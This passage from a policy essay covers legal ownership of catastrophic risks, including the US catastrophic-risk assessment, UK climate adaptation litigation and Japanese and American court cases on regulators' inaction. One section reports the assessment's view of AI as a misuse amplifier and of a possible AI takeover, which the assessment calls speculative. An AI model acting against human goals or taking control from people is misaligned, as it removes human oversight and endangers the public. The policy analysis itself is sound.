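Naming a lead may also make the other departments less careful, as it did in the invented example of shared blame. The missing plans for jobs and schools are consistent with this but don't prove it. Under the 2011 strategy, the government was not expected to order people to stay at home, so the departments concerned had little reason to plan for a closed economy and might have had no plans even without a lead to rely on.

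The government's 2023 list of lead departments divides responsibility for the effects of severe storms. The health department leads on health, the transport department on aviation, the energy department on power supplies, and so on. The Cabinet Office coordinates from the outset if the storm will affect several areas. For infectious disease in England, the list names the health department at every stage, except for leaks from workplaces. A pandemic affects more of government than a storm does, so the list should divide a pandemic's effects in the same way, with the health department leading on the disease and each other department responsible for its own area.

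### What a lead department owns

The duty to monitor risks is the strongest part of the British system. Every listed risk has a department that must keep the assessment up to date, and outside experts now challenge the department's work. Monitoring can still fail if officials define a risk too narrowly, as they did when they planned for influenza and assumed other new diseases would cause only small outbreaks.

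Lead departments also have a duty to act, but it comes from government policy rather than an Act of Parliament. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 places its planning duties mainly on local bodies such as councils and emergency services. Until the government publishes its expectations of lead departments, there is no detailed standard for judging their preparations.

Lead departments have more of what they need for some risks than for others. The transport department has most of what it needs for volcanic ash, while the health department has only part of what it needs for a pandemic and has to persuade other departments to supply the rest. If they refuse, only the Prime Minister and the Cabinet can settle the matter.

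Accountability for failure is the weakest part of the lead department system. Ministers answer to Parliament for their departments, but a 5–25% chance of a pandemic over five years is roughly a 2–11% chance over two, so a minister or official who holds a post for two years will probably leave before the event they were supposed to prepare for, and long before any inquiry reports on it. That makes it more important to know who the owner is and to check their preparations while they are still in the job.

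In its September 2026 report on the Grenfell recommendations, the government gave the names and posts of the officials responsible for several of them, including Roger Hargreaves, the director of its crisis unit. It should therefore be practical to name the official responsible for risk 56 too.

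## Legal duties to assess national risks

British departments score the risks in the national risk register because government policy requires it, and a later government could let the work lapse without asking Parliament. A legal duty to assess removes that option by requiring governments to study certain risks and report on them at fixed intervals. Such duties are fairly easy to pass, since a study costs little and commits nobody to further spending. Their value depends on what the law requires after the report is finished.

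The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the government to assess the most severe risks a country could face, but then requires little more than planning for the aftermath. The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 requires the government to assess the risks from climate change and respond to each assessment with a programme of action. An independent committee then publishes its opinion of the results.

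### What Congress asked for

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorization act. Most of it is now in the U.S. Code, which defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

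The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the same department, must assess these risks. They must coordinate the work with senior representatives of more than a dozen other departments and agencies, from the Treasury to NASA, and regularly consult outside experts.

The first report was due on 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years. According to the U.S. Code, each must include:

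- experts' estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences
- an analysis of each of the most worrying threats, with the same estimates "where reasonably feasible and credible"
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
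- an account of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk, with proposals for assessing it better

The U.S. Code then sets out four further steps:

1. The Secretary adds an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the documents that set out how federal agencies work together in emergencies. The annex must contain a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. The Act gives no deadline.
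2. FEMA leads a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex.
3. The Secretary reports to Congress on the strategy and the exercise within a year of the exercise.
4. The Secretary recommends how the country should prepare to carry out the strategy, and which new powers agencies might need. The Act gives no deadline for this step either.

If the Secretary never adds the annex, the deadlines for the exercise and the later report never start to run.

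The strategy must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy fighting or otherwise unable to help much. It must explain how people would get basic necessities in those conditions, and how the government would encourage them to prepare so that they depend less on its help. These requirements all concern what happens after a catastrophe has begun, and the Act does not oblige anyone to make a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic less likely.

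### The committee that Congress left out

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a different bill in June 2022. *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the report of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, describes the version the committee sent to the full Senate. That version would have given the President 90 days to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, co-chaired by a senior representative of the President and a deputy head of FEMA. It would also have required the President, with the interagency committee's support, to submit the assessment and the strategy to Congress.

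The Act that became law ten days after that report has no such committee. It moved the President's duties to the Secretary of Homeland Security and limited the Secretary's new authority to coordinating and facilitating the assessments and reports. It also dropped the requirement for a separate report on whether the government could keep working through each kind of catastrophe. The bill would have required the assessment to be unclassified and the strategy to be public, apart from any classified annex, but the Act does not.

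Neither version gave anybody the job of reducing the risks, and each has a further weakness as a way of assigning them. A committee of some twenty departments and agencies divides responsibility among many people, and the White House pandemic office shows how easily a president can neglect a body that Congress has created there. A single Secretary is easier to blame but cannot instruct the Energy Department about nuclear weapons or the health department about laboratories, whereas a president's representative can at least pass on instructions from the president, who can.

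### The first assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the work to a research centre that the non-profit research organisation RAND runs for the department. Pielke (2024) wrote in *Global Existential Risks* that the work was published around the end of October 2024, about ten months after the Act's deadline.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews unclassified research on six threats. For each threat, it covers how a catastrophe could happen, what the effects would be, how good the evidence is, and what people could do about it. It counts four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of basic human capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. It looks beyond deaths because an event could kill relatively few people and still bring civil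 society to a halt.

| Threat | How likely | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide strikes roughly every 10 million years | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption roughly every 15,000 years | Constant |
| Severe climate change | Less than 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Rising |
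| Severe pandemics | Strong evidence that natural ones will increase, little evidence on engineered ones | Rising |
| Artificial intelligence | Deeply uncertain | Rising, by an unknown amount |

The Act called for a combined estimate of the risk over 30 years. It qualified its request for figures on each threat with "where reasonably feasible", but did not qualify its request for the combined estimate. The assessment's main findings do not include one. Willis and his colleagues explained that the evidence on several threats was too limited to support reliable numbers, and that the threats come from such different processes that comparing them by probability would be more misleading than informative.

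Some arithmetic supports them. A supereruption that happens once in 15,000 years has about a 0.2% chance of happening in any 30-year period. If the danger is spread evenly, an 80% chance of nuclear war over a century comes to about 38% over 30 years, while a negligible chance over a century stays negligible. The total would therefore depend almost entirely on which nuclear estimate the analysts picked.

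Still, without a figure, nobody can show in 2033 that the risk has risen more than the government expected in 2024, so an official who let it rise has less to explain.

The assessment also covers fewer threats than the Act seems to call for. Its six threats are close to the statute's examples, although the researchers treated "emerging technologies" as artificial intelligence and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. They used severe solar storms to illustrate ways of managing a risk, but did not assess them as a seventh threat.

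### What the assessment made of AI

Willis and colleagues described AI mainly as making other dangers worse. A malicious person could use it to cause a catastrophe, for instance by getting help to design a dangerous molecule, or an AI system could influence something critical in ways that conflict with human goals. A faulty warning system could falsely indicate that enemy missiles were on their way, and a leader could order a real strike in response.

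They saw too little evidence that such effects would produce a global catastrophe within the period they studied. They also found no compelling evidence that AI systems could take control from people in the next 30 years, and they called the idea of a catastrophe after such a takeover one of several "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". But they reported surveys in which specialists took the danger more seriously. In 2022, the median answer among 559 machine-learning researchers was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction, the same as in an identical 2016 survey.

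These conclusions do not fit well with the researchers' account of uncertainty. They called AI risk "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main causes work, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. If so, we can infer little about how likely a takeover is from a lack of evidence for one. The researchers warned in their chapter on method that low confidence in an outcome is not the same as low probability.

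AI also falls outside most of what the Act requires next. The researchers judged that planning for response and recovery did not apply to AI, because nobody could say which of many possible disasters to plan for. Yet the strategy that the Act attaches to federal emergency plans is about response. Some general preparations, such as stocks of food, would help after almost any catastrophe, including one that AI caused. The measures that the researchers listed specifically for AI were all preventive, and the Act assigns none of them to any agency: building safer systems, pausing development until safety rules exist, monitoring systems in use, and keeping the ability to withdraw them.

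The assessment's age is another problem. ChatGPT came out about three weeks before the Act became law, and the assessment rests on research published by 2024. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but the next American assessment is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval suits supervolcanoes, but an assessment of AI written in 2024 will be mostly out of date by 2033.

### After the report

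The assessment ended with five recommendations to "the United States and other countries". They included a larger research programme, more international cooperation, and plans that allow for uncertainty research will not remove. Another advised governments to develop plans and strategies once assessments had adequate evidence. This would leave the least understood threats until last, and the researchers had found little empirical evidence on AI. None of the five recommendations named an agency that should take charge of a threat.

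Asteroid risk already had an owner before the Act. NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016, six years earlier, and the researchers credited it with improving the country's ability to detect and defend against incoming objects. This was one reason they thought the risk might fall. Asteroids are also somewhat easier to manage than some other threats, since they follow predictable paths and nobody profits from making them more dangerous. But supervolcanoes are natural hazards too, and the researchers found no organised international effort to monitor them.

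No annex appears to be public, nor does any exercise to test one. FEMA published the first edition of its *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*, one of the plans that the Act requires the Secretary to supplement, in March 2023, well before the assessment. The annex may exist without being public, since Congress dropped the requirement to publish the strategy. If it does not exist, no deadline has passed that a member of Congress could cite in a complaint.

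FEMA has continued to run large national exercises. According to Legis1, a website that covers legislation, the current one began in April 2026 and runs into 2027. It tests how the country would cope with damage to critical infrastructure from cyberattacks carried out with a terrorist organisation's help. The scenario overlaps with the Act's assumption that infrastructure has failed, and its lessons could be useful, but the exercise meets the Act's requirement only if it tests the strategy in the annex.

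### Britain's five-year cycle

The two main parts of the Climate Change Act 2008 impose very different duties. One covers mitigation, or cutting the greenhouse gas emissions that cause climate change. The other covers adaptation, or preparing for effects such as floods, heatwaves and coastal erosion.

The Act requires the government to lay before Parliament, every five years, an assessment of the risks that climate change poses to the country. As soon as reasonably practicable afterwards, the government must follow this with a programme that sets out its adaptation objectives, its policies for meeting them and the dates for introducing those policies (*Friends of the Earth & Ors v Secretary of State for Environment*, High Court, 2024).

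The Climate Change Committee, an independent public body created by the same Act, advises ministers on each assessment, and they must take its advice into account. The minister has to respond to the assessment, and every two years the committee publicly evaluates that response in a report to Parliament on progress with the programme.

In the third cycle, the Committee's technical work identified 61 risks and opportunities, and the government adopted all of them in its January 2022 assessment. The programme followed in July 2023. For each risk, it sets a goal, lists actions and, unlike the public edition of the national risk register, names one or more departments. For threats to coastal communities, for example, it names the environment and housing departments, and the first of ten actions is to spend £5.2 billion on flood and coastal defences by 2027.

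The Committee has judged the programmes harshly. In March 2023 it assessed the second programme against 45 outcomes that a well-adapted country would need, and found fully credible plans for five and sufficient progress in delivery for none. In March 2024 it concluded that the third "falls far short of what is needed", since the government was making progress on only about 40% of the short-term actions needed to address urgent risks. It also complained that no sector had measurable goals. Its April 2025 progress report did not rate delivery as good for any outcome.

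Ministers must publish an answer to each assessment, so the Committee can compare one cycle with the next. By contrast, no outside body has to review the American assessment. The Committee's complaint has stayed much the same. It had already called for specific and measurable objectives in its advice before the second programme, but a decade of published criticism has not produced them.

### Why the 2024 claim failed

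Friends of the Earth, an environmental charity, challenged the third programme in court with two people affected by climate change. Kevin Jordan's house stood on an eroding stretch of the Norfolk coast, and the local council demolished it after a storm in late 2023. Doug Paulley, a wheelchair user with long-term health conditions, lives in a care home. He had bought air conditioning for his own room, but the shared rooms had none, so in hot weather he could not spend time with other residents.

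The claimants mainly argued that "objectives" must be specific and measurable, so that anyone can see whether the government has met them. The programme's goal on heat was to reduce the risk of high temperatures to health and wellbeing, which almost any improvement would satisfy. The claimants added that ministers had originally wanted measurable outcomes. Departments had been asked to write a plan for each risk, and on the claimants' account at least a third of the plans had been inadequate at some point, after which the environment department gave up on measures for every risk. The government replied that it had moved that work into the programme's monitoring section.

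Mr Justice Chamberlain rejected the argument in October 2024. A person worried about heart disease, he wrote, might aim to run 5 km in under 25 minutes or simply to get fitter. The second aim is vaguer, but it is still an objective that addresses the risk. Parliament had required objectives that address the risks without setting how ambitious or precise they must be. The Act also requires dates for introducing policies but not for achieving objectives. If an objective is weak, the Committee can say so and the minister must answer to Parliament.

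The claimants' second argument was that the minister had not properly considered whether the policies would work. They relied on two earlier emissions cases that Friends of the Earth had won under the same Act. In 2022 a judge found the government's plan for cutting emissions unlawful, partly because ministers had not properly considered the risk that individual policies would fail. In May 2024 another judge found the replacement plan unlawful, and the government had 12 months to produce a new one, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court finds the UK's Carbon Budget Delivery Plan Unlawful* (2024).

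Chamberlain thought the duties on emissions and adaptation were not comparable. The Act obliges the government to reach net zero emissions by 2050 and to keep within a limit, called a carbon budget, for each five-year period on the way, so the minister has to consider whether the policies together will meet those targets. The Act sets no numerical target for adaptation, so the law requires only that the minister consider delivery rationally. The High Court called this a "low hurdle" and held that the programme had cleared it.

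The claimants also relied on human rights. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Switzerland because of gaps in its laws on emissions, and had said that states must also take measures to adapt. Chamberlain held that states have wide freedom in choosing those measures, since no international target exists and the dangers differ from place to place. He counted the Committee's public criticism in the government's favour, as part of the system of scrutiny that Switzerland had lacked on emissions. In 2021 another judge had gone further and treated such criticism as a sign that the Act was working as Parliament intended.

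This is a sound reading of the Act, but its effect is odd. The Committee's power to publish its finding that the programme fell far short helped the government, even though the finding itself did not help the claimants show a breach.

### What each law requires next

The British Act contains two kinds of duty, which can be compared because they have the same advisory committee and often the same charity in court.

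| | American Act of 2022 | British Act of 2008, adaptation | British Act of 2008, emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment or plan | Every ten years | Every five years | After the government sets each carbon budget |
| What must follow | A strategy for coping with the aftermath, with no deadline | A programme of objectives and policies | Policies that the minister considers will meet the budget |
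| Required result | None | None that anyone can measure | Emissions within fixed limits |
| Outside check | None beyond Congress | The Committee publishes its judgement | The Committee publishes its judgement, and courts have struck down plans |

Friends of the Earth won two cases on the emissions duty, the only duty that requires a result, and lost one on a duty that does not. Three cases are a small sample, but the judge in the third also attributed the difference to whether the duty requires a result.

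Chamberlain also noted that a minister who chose precise, measurable objectives for adaptation would have to examine the risk of failure as carefully as the emissions cases require. As the law stands, a vague objective is therefore safer for a minister than an exact one. This gives officials who want to avoid blame a reason to keep objectives vague, so Parliament will have to require measurable goals if it wants them.

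Writing goals that ministers can fail to meet would be difficult but possible. The judge was right that no single figure could cover floods, heat and drought, and that choosing goals involves spending decisions that belong to politicians. Parliament could leave those decisions to ministers and still require goals that they can fail to meet. A promise that every care home will have a cool shared room by a given year would meet that requirement. Ministers could set a later year if money was short, but people like Paulley would know whether the government had kept its promise.

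### Does a duty to assess create an owner?

The best argument for these laws is that they stop governments from pleading ignorance. British bankers could once benefit from not knowing what their subordinates were doing, and governments can benefit in the same way from not knowing about dangers nobody has asked them to study. After the 2022 assessment, no British minister can claim that nobody foresaw overheating in homes and care homes. Outsiders can also quote an assessment, and the claimants could hardly have brought their case without one.

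A legal duty to assess risks works better when the assessment finds strong evidence of a danger, because an official who then ignores the danger looks negligent. When analysts find the evidence too thin to judge, as Willis and colleagues did with AI, an official can cite the report as a reason to wait. The American Act might therefore have given officials a more respectable excuse than ignorance, since they can say that the experts could not judge the risk.

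Knowing about a risk also does not make it anyone's job to reduce it. An assessment can replace action, as it did in the invented example of shared blame. After the American Secretary submits the first report, the Act sets no other date before 2033 unless the Secretary adds the annex. In Britain, the minister met the duty to publish a programme, but the independent Committee thought the programme inadequate.

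The duties may have achieved something. No one knows how little Britain would have done about adaptation without the Act, and some of the flood defences might owe their funding to the attention it attracts. But on the evidence so far, a duty to assess makes a risk harder to deny but does not give it an owner. A law can also give the risk an owner if it adds a duty to respond, with a goal that the government can fail to meet.

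### The four parts under the two laws

Both laws are strongest in their duty to monitor risks, and the British duty is stronger. British law requires an assessment every five years, and the Committee follows progress in between. American law requires one every ten years, and any monitoring in between is what agencies do for other reasons.

The duty to act on risks is much weaker than the duty to assess them. Britain's environment secretary must produce a programme but has no legal duty to achieve its objectives. The American Secretary must write a strategy for feeding and protecting people during a catastrophe, but the Act does not require anyone to prevent one.

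Neither minister has the means to reduce most of the risks. The American Act withholds new authority from the Secretary. In Britain, the environment department coordinates the programme and comments as a "critical friend" on policies that other departments send it, but many of the risks belong to those departments or to local councils. The Committee thought this arrangement had helped to limit the success of all three programmes, and that without change the government was unlikely to foster "true ownership of risks across all departments".

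The claimants in the 2024 case were right on one point. Under equality law, a minister must personally consider how a decision will affect groups such as disabled people. The environment secretary had relied on no department having reported a problem. Chamberlain held that this was not enough, partly because no single department could see the overall picture. The judge refused to let this part of the claim proceed because the minister had since made a proper assessment and left the programme unchanged. Still, the ruling shows that Parliament can give a minister a duty that the minister cannot delegate. Parliament has not imposed such a duty to ensure that 61 goals in many departments together prepare the country for climate change.

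A British minister is held accountable for failure through a published judgement every two years and questions in Parliament, but under the adaptation duties a court will not assess the quality of the programme. The American Secretary answers to four committees of Congress. Because the reports are ten years apart, the Secretary who submits one will almost certainly have left office long before the next shows whether the risks have grown.

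## Making regulators answer in court for inaction

Britain's environment secretary won the 2024 climate adaptation case because the law left the quality of the programme largely to the minister's judgement. Courts have sometimes gone further with public bodies that had the power to reduce a risk and didn't use it. Before people are harmed, a court can order an agency to make a decision it has been putting off, and afterwards it can make the state pay damages to the victims. Both are forms of liability for regulatory inaction. Unlike the lawsuits now facing AI companies, they target the regulator rather than the company that created the danger.

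Japan's Supreme Court has ruled on damages after several industrial disasters. American courts rarely award damages for inaction, but they have been ordering agencies to decide for decades.

### The Japanese test for an unused power

Article 1 of Japan's State Redress Act makes the state pay compensation when public employees, in the course of their duties, unlawfully harm someone on purpose or through negligence. This rule is harder to apply to an official who did nothing than to one who drives into a pedestrian, because most safety laws let a minister choose whether to give an order.

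Japan's Supreme Court treats a regulator's failure to use a power as unlawful when the failure goes beyond permissible limits and is extremely unreasonable. Judges consider the purpose of the law, the nature of the power and the circumstances at the time. The court applied this test in April 2004 in a case summarised in ELAW's *2001 (Ju) 1760*. The claimants were coal miners who had contracted a lung disease from dust while the trade ministry failed to enforce the mine safety rules. Claimants must also show that they would have escaped harm if the minister had used the power.

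### Minamata

Six months later the court applied the test to the industrial poisoning at Minamata, in southern Japan. A factory owned by the chemical company Chisso had discharged methyl mercury into the sea there, and people who ate the local fish and shellfish suffered severe damage to the brain and nerves.

The case note *Xs v. Japan and Kumamoto Prefecture* sets out what officials knew and when. A doctor at Chisso's factory reported the illness to the local health centre on 1 May 1956. By January 1957 doctors had identified 54 patients, 17 of whom had died, and the authorities had provisionally concluded that polluted fish might be the cause. In 1958 the health ministry said the poison probably came from a factory in the city. The trade ministry, which was responsible for industry, wanted the health ministry to say nothing definite until somebody had identified the substance.

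By 1959 there were 71 patients and 28 deaths. The trade ministry told Chisso to block a drainage channel and install treatment equipment quickly, but it did not use its legal powers. Two water pollution laws allowed the government to designate a stretch of water, set limits on what factories could discharge into it, and then order a factory to treat its waste or stop using the equipment that produced it.

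The Supreme Court found that the government should have designated the bay and set a limit in November 1959. By the end of that month the state knew about the deaths, could have recognised that the cause was very probably an organic mercury compound from Chisso's factory, and was able to measure the mercury in the waste. The minister could then have issued an order in December, and the state was liable for people who fell ill from eating the fish after that. Kumamoto Prefecture was also liable, under fishing regulations whose direct purpose was to protect fish stocks, because the court thought they could also serve to protect the people who ate the fish.

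The ruling matters for unclaimed risks because it did not let officials wait for scientific certainty. The exact compound was still in doubt in 1959, and the trade ministry had used that doubt as a reason for silence. The claimants sued in October 1982 but did not win until October 2004, almost 45 years after the minister should have acted. The Japan Times Weekly's *State to blame for Minamata disease* (2004) reports that the government did not officially name the cause until 1968. Most other groups of victims gave up their legal claims in a political settlement in 1995. *A Minamata Verdict and an Administrative Travesty* describes how one small group, whose members had moved away from Minamata, refused the settlement and went on to win. The ruling still left open who counted as a victim. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Japan* (2023) reports that a district court in Osaka ordered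 the state and others to pay ¥350 million to 128 people who had not been eligible for an earlier relief scheme.

### Asbestos in factories and on building sites

The Sennan district of Osaka had many small workshops that spun and wove asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung disease and cancer. Most of the firms had closed by the time their former workers fell ill, so there was nobody to sue but the government. According to *Historic Asbestos Ruling by Japanese Supreme Court* (Kazan-Allen, 2014), a campaigner's account, the court found that by 1958 the government should have required factories to install equipment that removed dust from the air. The government had issued only advisory guidelines. Its liability ended in 1971, when it made the rules compulsory.

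The Japan Times (2014) also reported that the court ordered the state to pay ¥330 million in one lawsuit and sent another back to a lower court to settle the amounts. The two cases had taken eight years, during which more than a dozen claimants died. The sum was small for a government, but the ruling established that an agency with the power to make a rule may not be able to rely on having given advice instead. Much of what the Financial Policy Committee can do outside banking is also advice, although it cannot make such rules itself.

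In a ruling on construction workers, the Supreme Court of Japan (2021) held the state liable from 1 October 1975, when it tightened its asbestos regulations but did too little for building sites. The court found that the state should have used its supervision to ensure that asbestos products carried warnings and that sites displayed them, and should have required employers to make workers wear masks indoors. Japan had imported a record 352,110 tons of asbestos in 1974, and about 70% of all its asbestos imports ended up on building sites.

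The ruling extended the state's responsibility in two ways. The labour ministry had based its argument on what it knew, but the court also considered what the ministry would have known if it had investigated. Officials could have measured how much dust indoor builders were breathing. The court also held that the duty to ensure warnings protected people who worked on sites but were not employees, although the safety law was written mainly for employees.

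In the same judgment, the court dealt with a version of the problem of many hands. Carpenters had handled asbestos boards from many manufacturers, and nobody could tell whose boards had made them ill. The court found that boards of the types made by three companies accounted for about a third of the carpenters' exposure, and made those companies jointly liable for a third of the harm.

### Why the state won over Fukushima

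The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. In July 2002 a government committee of earthquake experts estimated a 20% chance that a large, tsunami-causing earthquake would occur within 30 years somewhere along the trench off north-eastern Japan, an area that included the sea off Fukushima. The trade minister could order a nuclear operator to bring its plant up to the technical standards or stop using it.

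The operator, TEPCO, resisted the estimate at first, and the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, the regulator within the trade ministry, accepted its explanations in August 2002. In 2008 an affiliated company calculated for TEPCO that such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the south-eastern edge of the site. TEPCO decided to have an engineering society study the question further before taking any measures. On 11 March 2011 a far bigger earthquake sent water across almost the whole site, disabling the emergency power systems. Three reactors overheated and released large amounts of radioactive material.

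Thousands of evacuees sued the state as well as TEPCO. Fourteen lower-court rulings had divided evenly on the state's liability, according to International Bar Association's *Courts order Japanese government to pay damages for historic nuclear disaster*. In June 2022 the Supreme Court of Japan (2022) cleared the state by three votes to one. The majority did not rule on whether the minister's inaction had been extremely unreasonable. It went straight to causation:

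1. If the minister had issued an order based on the 2002 estimate, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall, since Japanese practice was to keep water off nuclear sites altogether.
2. Before the accident, experts did not generally think that a seawall was insufficient, so the court could not assume that TEPCO would have taken other measures as well.
3. TEPCO would have designed the wall for the estimated tsunami, which would have come over the south-eastern side and flooded the ground near the main buildings to a depth of about 2.6 metres. The real one also came over the eastern side, and the water there reached about 5.5 metres.
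4. The wall would therefore probably have failed to keep the water out, and a similar accident could well have happened anyway.

Justice Kusano, who agreed with the result, applied a test more favourable to the victims. He asked whether the plant would have failed if the tsunami had been only as large as the estimate. If so, fairness might require the state to pay, because it had ignored that danger. He concluded that the plant would probably have survived, but partly by luck. On the day, for instance, one reactor happened to be drawing its power through its neighbour because of construction work. He thought that the state's having to rely on such coincidences to escape liability would be a strong reason to find that it had neglected its duty.

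Justice Miura dissented because he thought the minister should have issued an order by about July 2003. A seawall takes years to design and build, and in the meantime any flood would disable all the emergency power systems at once, because they were on the ground floor or in the basement. TEPCO would have had to make those rooms watertight, which was quicker and which some plants in Japan and abroad had already done to some extent. He accepted that the actual tsunami was larger than the estimate, but thought watertight rooms built with a proper safety margin would probably have kept the power on.

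He also thought the ministry had misunderstood its powers when it argued that it could not use this kind of order to correct a plant's basic design. Nobody at the agency seems to have assessed whether the plant met the standards after 2002, and Miura compared this to having "practically no organization" in charge of the power. By his account, the tsunami was close to an unclaimed risk, even though a statute had given a named minister the power to deal with it.

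The justices disagreed mainly about the second step. The majority judged what TEPCO would have done by what experts then considered normal. Miura replied that the law required protection against even extremely rare disasters, and that officials had let the normal standard stay low by neglecting the question. His argument is stronger on this point, because under the majority's approach a regulator that never asks for a precaution can later defend itself on the grounds that nobody asked for it. His prediction that watertight doors would have held is less certain.

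The ruling also has an awkward effect on incentives, because the state may owe less after a worse disaster. Suppose a regulator ignores a forecast of a two-metre flood. The state may have to pay if two metres of water arrive and a wall would have kept them out, but if four metres arrive, it can argue that the wall would have been useless.

In response to the judgment, the chief cabinet secretary said he understood the state's failure to use its powers to be "not illegal", according to JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, although the court had left that question open. The ruling left TEPCO solely responsible for about ¥1.4 billion in the four lawsuits (The Japan Times, 2022), and lower courts have followed it since. In August 2026, 176 evacuees settled with TEPCO and withdrew their claims against the government (Jiji Press, *Fukushima N-Plant Evacuees Settle with TEPCO*, 2026). On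 2 September, a court in Osaka awarded 103 people a total of about ¥90 million from TEPCO and nothing from the state (Jiji Press, *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations*, 2026).

### The American exception for discretion

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States government for negligence, but its discretionary function exception bars damages claims over an official's use of discretion, or failure to use it, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". An American court considers only whether the official had the kind of choice that the exception protects, and not, as a Japanese court would, how badly the official used that choice.

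The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) set out a test for when the federal government is immune from lawsuits over its agencies' decisions. Kevan Berkovitz caught polio from a dose of vaccine he swallowed in 1979, when he was two months old, and was left almost completely paralysed. His family argued that one federal body had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required safety data, and that another had released an unsafe batch.

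The court held that the exception protects only choices, so it does not apply when a statute, regulation or policy tells officials exactly what to do, and the family can sue. When officials do have a choice, the exception protects it only if it involves a judgement about public policy, because Congress wanted to stop judges from "second-guessing" such decisions through damages claims. The law did not allow the agency to issue a licence without the data, so that part of the Berkovitz claim could go ahead.

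The court contrasted this with its 1984 decision on aircraft inspections. The Federal Aviation Administration had only spot-checked manufacturers' compliance, and victims of two air accidents sued. They lost because deciding how to spread a limited number of inspectors was a policy choice.

The U.S. Supreme Court widened the exception in *U.S. v. Gaubert* (1991). A shareholder in a failed savings and loan association, a kind of mortgage lender, blamed federal regulators for how they had supervised its managers and intervened in its daily business. The court ruled that the exception could cover day-to-day decisions as well as high policy. If the rules give officials discretion, judges must presume that the officials used it on policy grounds. The test is whether the decision is open to policy analysis, regardless of what the official was actually thinking.

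*Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government* (Sisk, 2025) shows how far lower courts have extended this immunity. For four years, staff at Olympic National Park in Washington State discussed an aggressive 370-pound mountain goat. The head of the park's wildlife branch warned in writing that it might be only a matter of time before someone got hurt. The park's manual allowed staff to kill such animals if they endangered the public. In 2010 the goat gored a hiker, Robert Boardman, and stood over him while he bled to death.

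After his widow sued, the government said that visitors liked to see the goats. It had never had a policy of keeping dangerous goats for visitors, but the appeal court dismissed the case because the government could have adopted one. Sisk counted 78 cases under this approach, of which the government won 69. Injured people therefore seldom win the argument about policy when a judge rules on it. The share doesn't measure how often they get nothing, because strong claims may be more likely to settle before a ruling.

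An American court would probably have dismissed the Minamata claim, since no rule specified when ministers had to designate a bay. The American approach also gives agencies a reason to write vague rules, because an agency can be liable for breaking a firm instruction it wrote for itself but usually isn't liable if it leaves itself discretion.

### Orders to decide

American law is more generous to people who sue before or during the harm and want a decision instead of money. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires courts to compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". Anyone can petition an agency to make, change or repeal a rule, and the agency must answer within a reasonable time. An agency that misses a statutory deadline has unlawfully withheld action. If no law sets a deadline, the court must decide whether the delay is unreasonable.

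The usual guide comes from a 1984 case in which the Telecommunications Research and Action Center, known as TRAC, complained that the federal telecommunications regulator had taken years to decide whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds. The appeal court in Washington, DC, listed what judges should consider, and lawyers call these the TRAC factors:

- Agencies must work to a "rule of reason" in how long they take.
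- If Congress has given a timetable or some other sign of the speed it expects, that helps to define what is reasonable.
- Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
- The court should consider what a faster decision would do to the agency's other priorities.
- It should consider who suffers from the delay, and how much.
- It does not have to find that the agency behaved improperly.

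The U.S. Supreme Court limited such suits in 2004. Environmental groups complained that the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, had let off-road vehicles damage parts of Utah that Congress might one day protect as wilderness. The law required the Bureau to keep the land suitable for that protection. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance*, the justices unanimously held that a court can compel an agency to take only "a discrete agency action that it is required to take". ELR's summary, *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), explains that the Bureau had to meet the objective but could choose how. The promises in its land use plans were not binding commitments either.

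A court can therefore order an agency to answer a petition about one chemical by a certain date, but not to protect the public from chemicals in general. This seriously limits suits over unclaimed risks, where the complaint is usually that nobody is doing the job. Petitioners have to turn the neglect into a specific question that some agency must answer.

### Fourteen years on one pesticide

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that American farmers sprayed on fruit, vegetables and other crops. Manufacturers had agreed in 2000 to end nearly all household uses because of the danger to children, but residues were still legal on food. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the permitted residues, which it calls tolerances. The efforts of campaigners to end them went as follows:

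| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2007 | Two campaign groups, the Pesticide Action Network and the Natural Resources Defense Council, petition the EPA to revoke all the tolerances |
| July 2013 | A federal appeal court refuses to order a decision, since the EPA has given a timetable |
| August 2015 | After the EPA fails to keep to it, the court calls the delay "egregious" and sets a deadline |
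| Autumn 2015 | The EPA proposes to revoke the tolerances |
| March 2017 | Under a new administration, and two days before its final deadline, the EPA rejects the petition |
| April 2019 | The court gives the EPA 90 days to rule on the groups' objections, and in July it rejects them |
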